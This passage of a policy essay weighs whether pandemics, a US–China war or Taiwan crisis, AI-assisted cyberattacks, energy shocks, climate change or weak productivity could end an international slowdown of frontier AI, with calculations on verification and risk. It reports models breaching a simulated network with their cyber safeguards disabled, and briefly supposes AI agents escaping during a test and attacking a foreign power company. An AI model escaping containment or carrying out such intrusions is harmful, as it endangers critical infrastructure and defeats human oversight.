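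The need for a new model would probably outlast the time it takes to build one. WHO's emergency declaration for COVID-19 ran from January 2020 to May 2023, much longer than a company would need to train and release a model. But Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, so a model released a year into the pandemic would be too late to help design the first vaccines and would mostly help with new variants and drugs.

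Responding to a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 would depend little on frontier AI, but responding to one that resisted vaccines the way HIV does could depend on it heavily. Unless such a virus appeared, a pandemic would justify wider access to existing models, more computing power for scientists and perhaps an exemption for a specialized model, but not an end to the slowdown.

Cancer and other chronic diseases easily pass the first three tests, since they are certain, universal and permanent. Their frontier dependence is uncertain but probably higher than a pandemic's, because a better model would have decades to help. They are unlikely to end a slowdown suddenly, since their toll doesn't spike. They are more likely to make a long slowdown harder to renew each time it comes up for a vote, especially if AI-designed drugs start to succeed and patients can name the treatments they are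 waiting for.

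## War and cyberattack: cases and forecasts

An army has to be stronger than its opponent's, whereas a vaccine protects Americans just as well if China has it too. Two rivals that slow their AI development by the same amount therefore lose little military strength relative to each other. But each has to believe that the other is slowing down. If one government stops believing this and restarts, the other has to follow or fall behind, much as the United States resumed nuclear tests in 1961 after the Soviet Union did.

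### How suspicion can end restraint

NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that a great power needs its own cutting-edge AI for both economic and military reasons. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, countries therefore risk defeat if they slow down alone, just as companies do.

A simple calculation shows how much suspicion it takes. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival has secretly restarted. If the rival has, continuing to wait means falling behind, a loss of *L*. If the rival has not, restarting wrecks a working slowdown and brings back the danger it was meant to reduce, a loss of *C*. Restarting then looks better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

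*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If officials consider falling behind a cheating rival as bad as needlessly ending a slowdown the rival was honoring, they restart development once they think cheating is more likely than not. If they consider falling behind nine times worse, they restart once they put the chance of cheating above 10 percent. A military crisis makes a restart more likely because falling behind matters more when fighting seems close, and because officials are readier to believe that the other side is cheating.

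This logic applies only between countries with similar AI capabilities. In a war against a much weaker opponent, the stronger side is already ahead, and its military may just want to use the models it has.

### What the Pentagon wanted in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence to help officers choose targets. Maven grew out of a drone-footage project that Google employees protested in 2018. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

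One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

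If the officials are right about the causes, a more capable model would probably not have saved the school. It would have had the same outdated intelligence, and people who ignore a colleague's warning can also ignore a model's. One team handling a thousand targets in a day has less than 90 seconds for each, unless someone has checked them beforehand. The United States also did not need a better model to keep its lead over Iran, which has no frontier AI.

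The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused to remove guardrails against using it for autonomous weapons, for which it considered AI too unreliable, or for mass domestic surveillance, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritize defense orders. When negotiations failed, he instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two other laws, and President Trump banned its products across the government, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

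The courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors, and one of the two designations. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had unlawfully retaliated (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, a distinction that Popular AI (2026) considers central to the case in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

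On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

Hegseth wanted fewer limits on a model that already existed, so the dispute is weak evidence of military demand for faster progress. It does show how far a government may go to punish a company that refuses its demands. An official who wanted a new model could threaten a reluctant developer with the same penalty. But it mostly sends business to competitors, so it would achieve little if every developer had agreed to slow down and refused the work. The Defense Production Act would be a more direct threat, though no court has decided whether the government could use it to make a company train a model.

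On September 30, Hegseth announced his other large AI project of the year, an Autonomous Warfare Command. He promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'*). The command is to bring together the military's scattered drone programs and begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorize its creation.

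The command's mission is to supply large numbers of cheap drones and to win the "cost exchange" by making each fight cost the enemy more than it costs the United States. The deadlines in the memo Vincent obtained concern career paths for robotics specialists, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander. Better frontier models could help engineers design drones and help staff plan how to use thousands of them. But the software inside a cheap drone has to run on a small chip, often without a radio link, so it will usually be specialized AI.

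In all three cases the military wanted to use existing technology more widely or with fewer restrictions, but none involved an opponent with comparable AI. A government preparing to fight China would have much stronger reasons to want a better model than its rival's, and that advantage could matter soonest in cyberattacks.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using software that lets AI agents run much of an attack. Security professionals had built these tools to test their own defenses, but attackers combined them with cheap open models, whose weights anybody can download, or with illegally resold access to closed ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly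 used in an October breach at the European Commission.

American agencies have seen similar attacks. The FBI said on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, but it did not identify the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

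The attacker's identity will influence how governments respond. The Hugging Face attack led to restraint, but an attack by a hostile state would more likely produce calls to speed up. The head of the NCSC has attributed most attacks on British infrastructure to such states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous AI against several government organizations in another Asian country by mid-August. It urges the United States to build "cyber overmatch", meaning clear superiority over any opponent. Booz Allen is a defense contractor that would profit from such a build-up, but officials who distrust China may still be persuaded.

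### Whether defenders need better models

The best evidence that they do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which follows many good security practices and contains no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did when they attacked it with their cyber safeguards switched off. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the costs:

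| Model | Successful attacks | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed attempts | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 attempts | $168 |

All three models came out between July and November 2026. A company that used Sol to search its network for weaknesses would probably have missed a route that either Astra model could find, so a model's capability matters to defenders.

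The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. No security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But it thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards.

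In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can find and fix its faults before release. Attackers can already remove the safety training from open models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Saxe concludes that companies should make the best models widely available and monitor them for abuse. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, also argues for giving defenders access to the most capable AI.

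Both are asking for access to existing models. AI companies could give that access to hospitals, software makers and power companies without ending a slowdown, as they could for vaccine laboratories in a pandemic.

The NCSC has responded to the attacks it has seen with basic security advice. None of the exploited weaknesses was new, and good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. On December 1, after the Zero Energy results, the agency asked organizations to take systems off the internet wherever possible and to fix faults in the rest within hours. In September, the security researcher David Bianco (2026) gave companies similar advice about the slowdown in *Should you care about an “AI slowdown?”*, writing that the basics remained their best bet even with AI advancing rapidly.

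This reply works better for the attacks of fall 2026 than for later ones. Two models got into Zero Energy even though it already followed many of the recommended practices. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells every organization that the progress of frontier models has changed its risks. AISI's work suggests that open models trail the frontier by four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to reach similar hacking ability during 2027.

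Finding faults is also no longer the main difficulty for many defenders. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Every organization that runs the affected software has to install the fixes. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described cyber responders as strained after a wave of critical disclosures called "Black October". A better model would find still more faults, but it would help most if it could also write reliable fixes and install them without breaking anything. The NCSC does not yet consider autonomous defenses mature enough to rely on.

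A slowdown could even help defenders. Each new generation of models finds weaknesses that the last one missed, so a network that was safe in July may be unsafe by December. If the best models stopped improving, defenders could use them to find and fix weaknesses in their systems, and be fairly well protected by the time attackers got equally strong models. Altman made a version of this argument in the summer, saying that pacing might be necessary to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

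The argument fails if a hostile state keeps improving its models in secret. Defenders would then face attacks that they could not anticipate with their existing models, however long they searched. Whether they need a more capable model therefore depends mostly on whether everyone else has really slowed down.

### The chance of a war or a crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had ordered the military to be ready to invade the island by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

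In late 2024 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 357 experts for *Welcome to 2035*. About 65 percent agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, and about 40 percent expected a world war, described as a multifront conflict among great powers, by 2035. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so someone who thinks war is 51 percent likely counts the same as someone who is certain of it. The survey is also two years old.

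An estimate based on history is lower. Great powers last fought a full-scale war against each other in Korea, where the fighting ended in 1953. With no such war in the 73 years since, the chance is 1 in 75 a year under a standard rule for rare events, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years. A crisis over Taiwan is more likely than a war. By the usual count there have been four since 1954, the latest in 2022, when China held large exercises around the island after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives.

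| Event | Chance per year | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between great powers | 1.3% | 2.6% | 12% | 23% |
| Crisis over Taiwan | 5.6% | 11% | 44% | 68% |

The estimates in both rows depend on the future resembling the past. China's military is far stronger than it was during the crisis of 1995–96, so the true chances may be higher. If the survey's 40 percent were the probability of a great-power war within ten years, the annual chance would be about 5 percent, almost four times the historical figure.

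The second row matters more than the first for a slowdown of frontier AI, because governments start preparing for war long before they know whether it will happen. The United States and China could each restart frontier training during a crisis that ended without fighting.

### How a Taiwan war could slow AI by force

A war over Taiwan could also slow AI development, because most of the world's best chips are made there. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, which perform calculations. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, has since opened a factory in Arizona, but losing the factories in Taiwan would still cut off most new AI chips for years.

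Chips already in data centers would keep working. A company that expected its computing power to quadruple in a year, as in Gan's scenario, would be limited to the chips it already had. It could still carry out a large training run by diverting chips from serving customers, and in a war the government might order it to do so.

Such a shortage would slow the growth of AI without providing the other benefits of a planned slowdown. Military projects would probably get the remaining chips first, safety researchers would have to compete with them for computing power, and evaluators would lose access to secret work. The shortage might also narrow the American lead, because US companies depend heavily on TSMC, while export controls have already pushed Chinese companies toward chips made in China. American officials who expected a war might therefore want to finish a large training run before it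 began.

### Why verification decides whether fear spreads

The United States and China start with little trust in each other. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China had called the American companies' campaign a "Cold War tactic". That suspicion is understandable, because the United States would stay ahead if both countries froze AI development today. American fears may be partly mistaken, but they can still end a slowdown. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points to evidence that the idea of a race with China is based on misconceptions about Chinese priorities, and argues that the idea damages cooperation.

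The United States and China have agreed on a limit for military AI before. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping this commitment, but each has little to gain by breaking it, since a leader loses nothing by keeping the decision. Secretly training frontier AI could bring a real advantage, so a similar statement about training would not be enough.

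A hotline for AI incidents would help governments tell accidents from attacks. If American AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was deliberate. But a hotline works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline also cannot show whether either country is secretly training a new model.

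Inspections could reduce suspicion of cheating. Suppose each government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is cheating, and that inspectors would catch a cheater 80 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the suspicion falls to about 2 percent (0.1 × 0.2, divided by 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9). That is well below the 10 percent at which officials in the earlier example end the slowdown.

If a crisis over Taiwan then raised the initial suspicion to 40 percent, a clean inspection would lower it only to about 12 percent, and the officials would restart. With inspectors who catch 95 percent of cheaters, suspicion would fall to about 3 percent. Inspections good enough for quiet years may therefore fail in a crisis, when the two countries most need them. Each country would also have to keep admitting the other's inspectors throughout.

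Large data centers are fairly easy to find because they use a lot of electricity. It is harder to tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers, and harder still to find a small team with a better training method. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their draft treaty because the parties do not trust each other. In *First look* (2026), *Axios* reported on a plan for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would develop AI gradually over perhaps a decade.

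The AI Futures Project wants an early American pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, Lifland would also have the United States try to slow China down. The pause might reduce Chinese suspicion, but the plan to slow China could revive it, since officials in Beijing can read that plan too and may wonder whether Washington is already carrying it out.

### Verdict on the four tests

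War between the United States and China is unlikely during any short slowdown but a serious possibility over ten or twenty years. There is a nearly even chance of a crisis severe enough to frighten both governments within ten years. AI-assisted cyberattack is the most credible of these threats because it is already happening.

Cyberattacks affect almost every country, but a military need felt by only one country can also end a slowdown. If American officials alone became convinced that China was cheating and restarted frontier AI development, China would soon feel the same need to restart.

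The needs created by war and cyberattack would both last long enough for a new model to help. A battle over Taiwan might end within weeks, before a company could train one, but the rivalry behind it has lasted for decades. Cyberattacks will continue as long as people run software with security flaws.

So far, neither war nor cyberdefense has depended much on better frontier models. The Pentagon wanted large numbers of drones and broader use of existing models, while the victims of the fall's cyberattacks mostly needed to fix known security gaps. Both would depend heavily on better models if a rival's models pulled ahead, and officials might act as if that had happened when it had not. War is therefore a greater threat to an international slowdown than a pandemic is, even though a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 may be more likely. For a slowdown to survive a crisis over Taiwan, governments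 would need to have inspectors in each other's data centers before the crisis starts.

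## Energy and climate emergencies: system models and supply shocks

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply, considers the energy shock caused by the Iran war the largest in history. A sudden energy shortage makes data centers more expensive to run, so it might strengthen a slowdown of frontier AI. But some technology executives cite climate change, which is slow and lasting, as a reason to build more capable AI.

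### How much electricity AI uses

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7 percent of all electricity and 17 percent more than in 2024. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts average growth at 12 percent a year over the five years to 2024. The agency expects data centers to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3 percent of the total, and consumption at AI-focused data centers to triple.

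This forecast has hardly changed since 2025, despite a boom in investment, because builders cannot get equipment fast enough. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines among the bottlenecks, with delays of years. The IEA also expects the current shortage of memory chips to last at least through 2027.

A single training run uses little of the electricity that data centers consume. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, so a 30-day run takes about 0.1 terawatt-hours, or 0.02 percent of what data centers used in 2025. Experiments and reinforcement learning add to that, but a company that delays a run normally uses the chips for other work. A slowdown of frontier AI would therefore save little electricity unless it also led companies to build fewer data centers, and a government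 facing an electricity shortage would have no strong reason to ask for a slowdown.

Higher electricity prices would not discourage training much either. An H100 costs $25,000 or more and uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a 30 percent rise in the price of power would add only about $300 a year. A grid that could not supply a new data center at all would be a much bigger obstacle for a developer.

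### The fuel shock of 2026

The war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and temporarily cut off nearly 20 percent of the world's liquefied natural gas, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). Gas prices in Asia and Europe climbed to their highest since the energy crisis of 2022–23. In the second quarter, wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were over 30 percent higher than a year earlier. Prices stayed about the same in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, and fell about 45 percent in Australia, thanks to renewables and batteries.

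More than four billion people live in countries that get over 30 percent of their oil through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026). About a month into the Iran war, Carbon Brief's *Iran war analysis* counted 185 policies, announcements and campaigns from 60 governments, mostly in east and south Asia. Bangladesh and Pakistan cut electricity use to save fuel, and India rationed gas using a list of priority customers.

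Several governments also loosened limits on coal. Fortune (2026) reported that Thailand began restarting two coal plants it had closed the year before, South Korea removed a cap that had held coal plants to 80 percent of capacity, and Japan let older plants run at full capacity for up to a year. Governments lifted these limits within weeks because the plants already existed and could produce power almost immediately, whereas a new frontier model could not have replaced the missing gas.

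None of these measures restricted AI training. In Southeast Asia, the gas shortage threatened to stall a data center boom, and companies signed contracts to supply the centers with clean power, according to China Daily's *SE. Asia's data boom faces energy squeeze* (2026). During the war, Iranian drones also hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site in Bahrain, Capacity reported.

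Governments have restricted data centers before because of their electricity use. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, partly for this reason, and began accepting a few proposals again in 2022. Such a limit slows construction in one place, but a developer with sites elsewhere can keep training models.

The most acute shortages lasted months, while the shock's effect on investment may last for decades. India withdrew most of its gas rationing in early July, after a ceasefire let shipments resume, according to IANS's *Govt withdraws emergency natural gas supply curbs* (2026). But Evans (2026), in *IEA*, still described the crisis as ongoing in December, and Gulf producers are planning pipelines to bypass the strait.

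### Emergency powers for AI's power supply

President Trump declared an energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and 13 months before the war began. He said the country's energy supply was inadequate and would get much worse as new technology increased demand. He ordered agencies to use emergency powers to speed up permits for oil, gas, coal, nuclear and some other projects, but the order's definition of energy left out wind and solar. Three days later, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would use the declaration to get power plants for AI data centers approved quickly.

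An April 2025 order required the Department of Energy to keep critical power plants from closing. The department then forecast that peak demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, about half of it from data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). In its most pessimistic case, demand would exceed supply for 817 hours a year, up from about 8. The department used this figure to show how much of the planned growth in AI the grid could not serve, and did not expect grid operators to let such shortages happen.

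Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the Department of Energy order power plants to run in an emergency. Since 2000 the department has used this power for 39 events, 23 of which began in 2025 or the first nine months of 2026. Many were ordinary heat waves, but the department also stopped old plants from closing, apparently without a request from the grid operators.

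One of these is the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was due to close on May 31, 2025. The department kept it open with a series of orders lasting up to 90 days each. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down one of the orders, finding that the law covers risks that need an immediate response, not planned closures. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists another order for Campbell, issued on November 13 and running until February 12, 2027. By then, the 90-day orders will have kept the plant open for more than 20 months past its planned closure. If a slowdown law allowed renewable 90-day exemptions for frontier training, officials could keep renewing one in the same way, and the company would have finished training its model by the time a court ruled against the exemption.

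During a power shortage in January 2026, the Department of Energy issued an order letting PJM direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. The department issued similar orders that summer. These orders relieve the grid without stopping the computers, so a training run can continue on diesel. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how often anyone had used the generators.

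In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centers bear more of the burden in a grid shortage, according to *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the right-wing magazine The New American. American policy has thus mostly treated the shortage as a reason to find more power for AI. The new plants and grid connections will outlast the emergency, so if companies are holding back training during it, they will have more computing power when they resume. That makes the jump in capabilities that Bostrom and Gan describe more likely.

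### How much AI could cut emissions

The world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to Evans's report on the IEA's latest outlook. The most cited estimate of what AI could do about it comes from *Green and intelligent*, by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues (2025). The paper covers electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together produce nearly half of the world's emissions.

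New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Stern and colleagues estimated how far AI could speed up this process for low-carbon products by making them cheaper, better or easier to get, and compared the result with business as usual. For example, AI could help manage grids with a lot of wind and solar power, or find plant proteins that taste more like meat. *AI and climate change*, a chapter of a 2025 IEA report, examines the narrower question of how much emissions would fall if people widely adopted existing AI applications.

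| Source of the change | Effect on yearly emissions in 2035, in billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| Electricity (Stern and colleagues) | −1.8 |
| Meat and dairy (Stern and colleagues) | −0.9 to −3.0 |
| Light road vehicles (Stern and colleagues) | −0.5 to −0.6 |
| All three sectors | −3.2 to −5.4 |
| Existing applications, widely adopted (IEA) | −1.4 |
| Data centers' own emissions (IEA) | +0.35 |
| Data centers' own emissions (Stern and colleagues) | +0.4 to +1.6 |

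The total from Stern and colleagues equals about 6 to 9 percent of the world's present greenhouse gas emissions. The IEA's figure is about 5 percent of energy-related emissions in 2035. Both are larger than data center emissions, but they describe what could happen if adoption went well.

The weakest assumption is that people will adopt these uses of AI. In 2025, the IEA found no momentum that would ensure adoption, and warned that without adoption the effect could be marginal. If only a quarter of the emissions savings the IEA considers possible were achieved, they would total 0.35 billion tonnes, just enough to offset emissions from data centers. In a later IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Data are also hard to get, since open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption.

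The range for meat and dairy is wide because it depends on how many people switch to alternative proteins, and taste and price affect that as much as research does. For electricity, Stern and colleagues assume that AI could raise the output of solar and wind capacity by up to a fifth. Better forecasts and grid management can reduce wasted power but can't increase the available wind or sunlight, so a gain that large seems optimistic except in places that now waste a lot of power. Stern and colleagues don't expect markets to deliver these reductions on their own and want governments to steer AI toward them.

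A rebound effect occurs when something becomes more efficient and people respond by using more of it. AI is an example. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025, partly because people moved on to more demanding tasks. Self-driving cars could similarly increase energy use if they drew passengers away from trains and buses.

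Economic growth could cause a larger rebound. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3 percent of final consumption. It also estimates that growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 percent that year. The two effects are about the same size, so AI might not reduce total energy use. It could still reduce emissions if the additional energy were clean, and the IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than AI's effect on growth.

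### The warming caused by a delay

These estimates make it possible to say roughly what a slowdown could cost the climate. The UN's climate science panel estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Suppose a slowdown delayed the largest reduction in the table, 5.4 billion tonnes a year, by ten years. The extra 54 billion tonnes would add

54 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.02°C.

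This figure is slightly off because some of these emissions are methane, which traps more heat than carbon dioxide but stays in the air for a shorter time. It also overstates the harm from a slowdown of frontier AI, because people could keep adopting existing models and building specialized AI.

A slowdown would do much more harm if it delayed a breakthrough that a frontier model would have led to. If AI could end all carbon dioxide emissions ten years earlier, it would prevent about 400 billion tonnes of emissions and 0.18°C of warming. That is a large benefit, but it would require replacing most of the world's power plants, vehicles, furnaces and boilers ten years early.

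Deaths from climate change hardly affect the earlier rule for when to stop waiting. WHO expects about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat stress, malaria, diarrhea and undernutrition. That is about 0.003 percent of the world's population, compared with the roughly 0.75 percent who die in a normal year. The estimate leaves out many causes, including war and storms, but even ten times as many deaths would move the threshold by only 0.03 percentage points.

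### Knowledge, permits and construction

A better AI model would help most with problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. In a 2023 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, the IEA found that about 35 percent of the emission cuts needed in 2050 would come from technologies that were not yet on the market, such as new kinds of batteries and cleaner ways to make steel and cement. The IEA also found that existing technologies could deliver more than 80 percent of the cuts needed by 2030.

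In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted about 380,000 stable crystals, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar cells. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample in 2024 and found little evidence of materials that were new, credible and useful. Researchers still have to make and test each promising material and work out how to manufacture it cheaply, so, as with drugs, a model that chose better candidates would be more useful than one that produced more of them.

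Fusion researchers must use magnets to hold in place a gas far hotter than the sun's core. In 2022 Google DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained a specialized AI system to control the magnets in an experimental reactor. Two years later, researchers at Princeton used another specialized system to predict a damaging instability 300 milliseconds in advance and avoid it. Fusion engineers also need wall materials that survive years of neutron bombardment, and the large reactors needed to test them take years to build.

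Weather forecasting matters to the climate because grid operators need to know how much wind and sunshine to expect. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In its developers' tests, it beat the leading conventional system on about 90 percent of measures. The European forecasting center put its own AI model into regular use in 2025. These models are specialized too, so a slowdown of frontier AI need not delay them.

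Many power projects that use already cheap technology are held up because developers need grid connections, permits, transformers, transmission lines and loans, and neighbors sometimes object. At the end of 2023, almost 2,600 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage, mostly solar, batteries and wind, were waiting for permission to connect to American grids. That was about twice the capacity of all the country's existing plants. Many of those projects will never be built, but those that are typically take about five years from application to operation.

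Better AI could shorten some of these delays. Existing models can draft environmental reports and check applications for errors, and engineers already use AI to get more capacity from existing power lines. A far more capable model might design transformers that are easier to make or direct robots that build power lines, though a town council could still reject a proposed line.

The fuel shock has done more than AI to speed up adoption. Since February 2026, 25 countries have announced new policies to promote electrification, and African and Asian countries have rapidly increased imports of solar panels and batteries, according to Xinhua. Buyers chose technology that was already for sale because of price and the fear of another blockade.

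### Eric Schmidt's bet

At a conference in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the best-known case for relying on AI to address climate change. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI and still have the problem. He argued that limiting AI's energy use would not save the climate, because other emissions are much larger, and that it might prevent discoveries that could help.

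The first part is mostly right by the IEA's figures, since data centers should cause only about 2 percent of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035. The second is harder to defend. If countries will miss their goals because they are poorly organized, they may fail to use what AI discovers for the same reason. James Temple of MIT Technology Review had made this reply a month earlier in *Sorry, AI won't "fix" climate change* (2024), after Altman wrote that "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace. Temple argued that the world already has many of the tools it needs and that the main obstacles are political and economic.

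Schmidt could answer that a cheap enough technology spreads without much organization. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s, and people now buy them in countries with little climate policy. If AI made clean steel or long-lasting batteries cheaper than the alternatives, buyers would switch. This is the best argument for the bet, and it depends on whether a more capable general model would find such technologies much sooner than specialized AI and today's models would.

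Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argue in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) that more efficient AI does not necessarily do less environmental harm, because companies and users may respond by using more of it, so nobody can judge AI's effect on the climate from efficiency gains alone. Oil companies also use AI to find and extract oil more cheaply, and a more capable general-purpose model would help them too.

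Schmidt was arguing against limits on AI's energy use, which are different from a slowdown of frontier AI. A government could let companies build as many data centers as the grid can support and still limit how fast their models become more capable. It could also reserve some of that computing power for research on batteries and steel. Anyone who accepts Schmidt's bet because AI can help materials research has reason to support reserving computing power for it, whether or not frontier training continues.

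### Verdict on an energy shock

The world has had about one large energy shock a decade since the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Assuming a 10 percent chance each year, the probability that another begins is about 1 percent within six weeks, 19 percent within two years and 65 percent within ten. An energy shock is therefore more likely during a long slowdown than a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19.

An energy supply shock is less widely shared among the people who matter most to a slowdown. The 2026 shock hurt importers in Asia and Europe but hardly changed American wholesale electricity prices. A shock might also end too soon for a new model to help, as India's rationing did. Responding to one depends very little on frontier AI, because a country short of gas needs fuel, power plants or lower demand.

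An energy shock is therefore unlikely to end a slowdown of frontier AI. It may slow the construction of data centers, but it gives companies little reason to stop training in existing ones. The main risk is that a government afraid of losing the AI race may use the emergency to increase the power supply for AI, as the United States has done since January 2025.

### Verdict on climate change

Climate change easily passes the first and third tests, since it is already happening and will outlast any slowdown. It affects every country, but not equally. Low-lying and hot countries have the most to gain from a breakthrough, while the American and Chinese governments, whose consent a slowdown would need, have other priorities. In a sudden climate disaster, such as simultaneous harvest failures in several regions, people would need grain, fertilizer and shelter long before they could use a new model.

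Cutting emissions over the next decade depends little on frontier AI, because most of the available cuts come from technology that people can already buy. The dependence is higher, but much less certain, for steel, cement and energy storage in the 2040s. Climate change is therefore a weak reason to end a slowdown of a few years, but a somewhat better reason to question one of several decades, especially if specialized AI fails to produce the technologies still needed.

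## Weak productivity: measured gains and dependence on AI investment

Weak productivity can hold down wages and tax revenue for decades without looking like an emergency. People who believed better AI would raise productivity might gradually lose patience with a slowdown of frontier AI. A recession could turn them against the slowdown much faster, because spending on AI now accounts for a large part of US economic growth.

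### Where productivity has stagnated

Economists usually measure technical progress by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain. If a bakery adds 10 percent more bakers and ovens and sells 12 percent more bread, its TFP has risen by about 2 percent. Output per hour is easier to measure, but it usually grows faster than TFP because it also rises when firms buy more machines.

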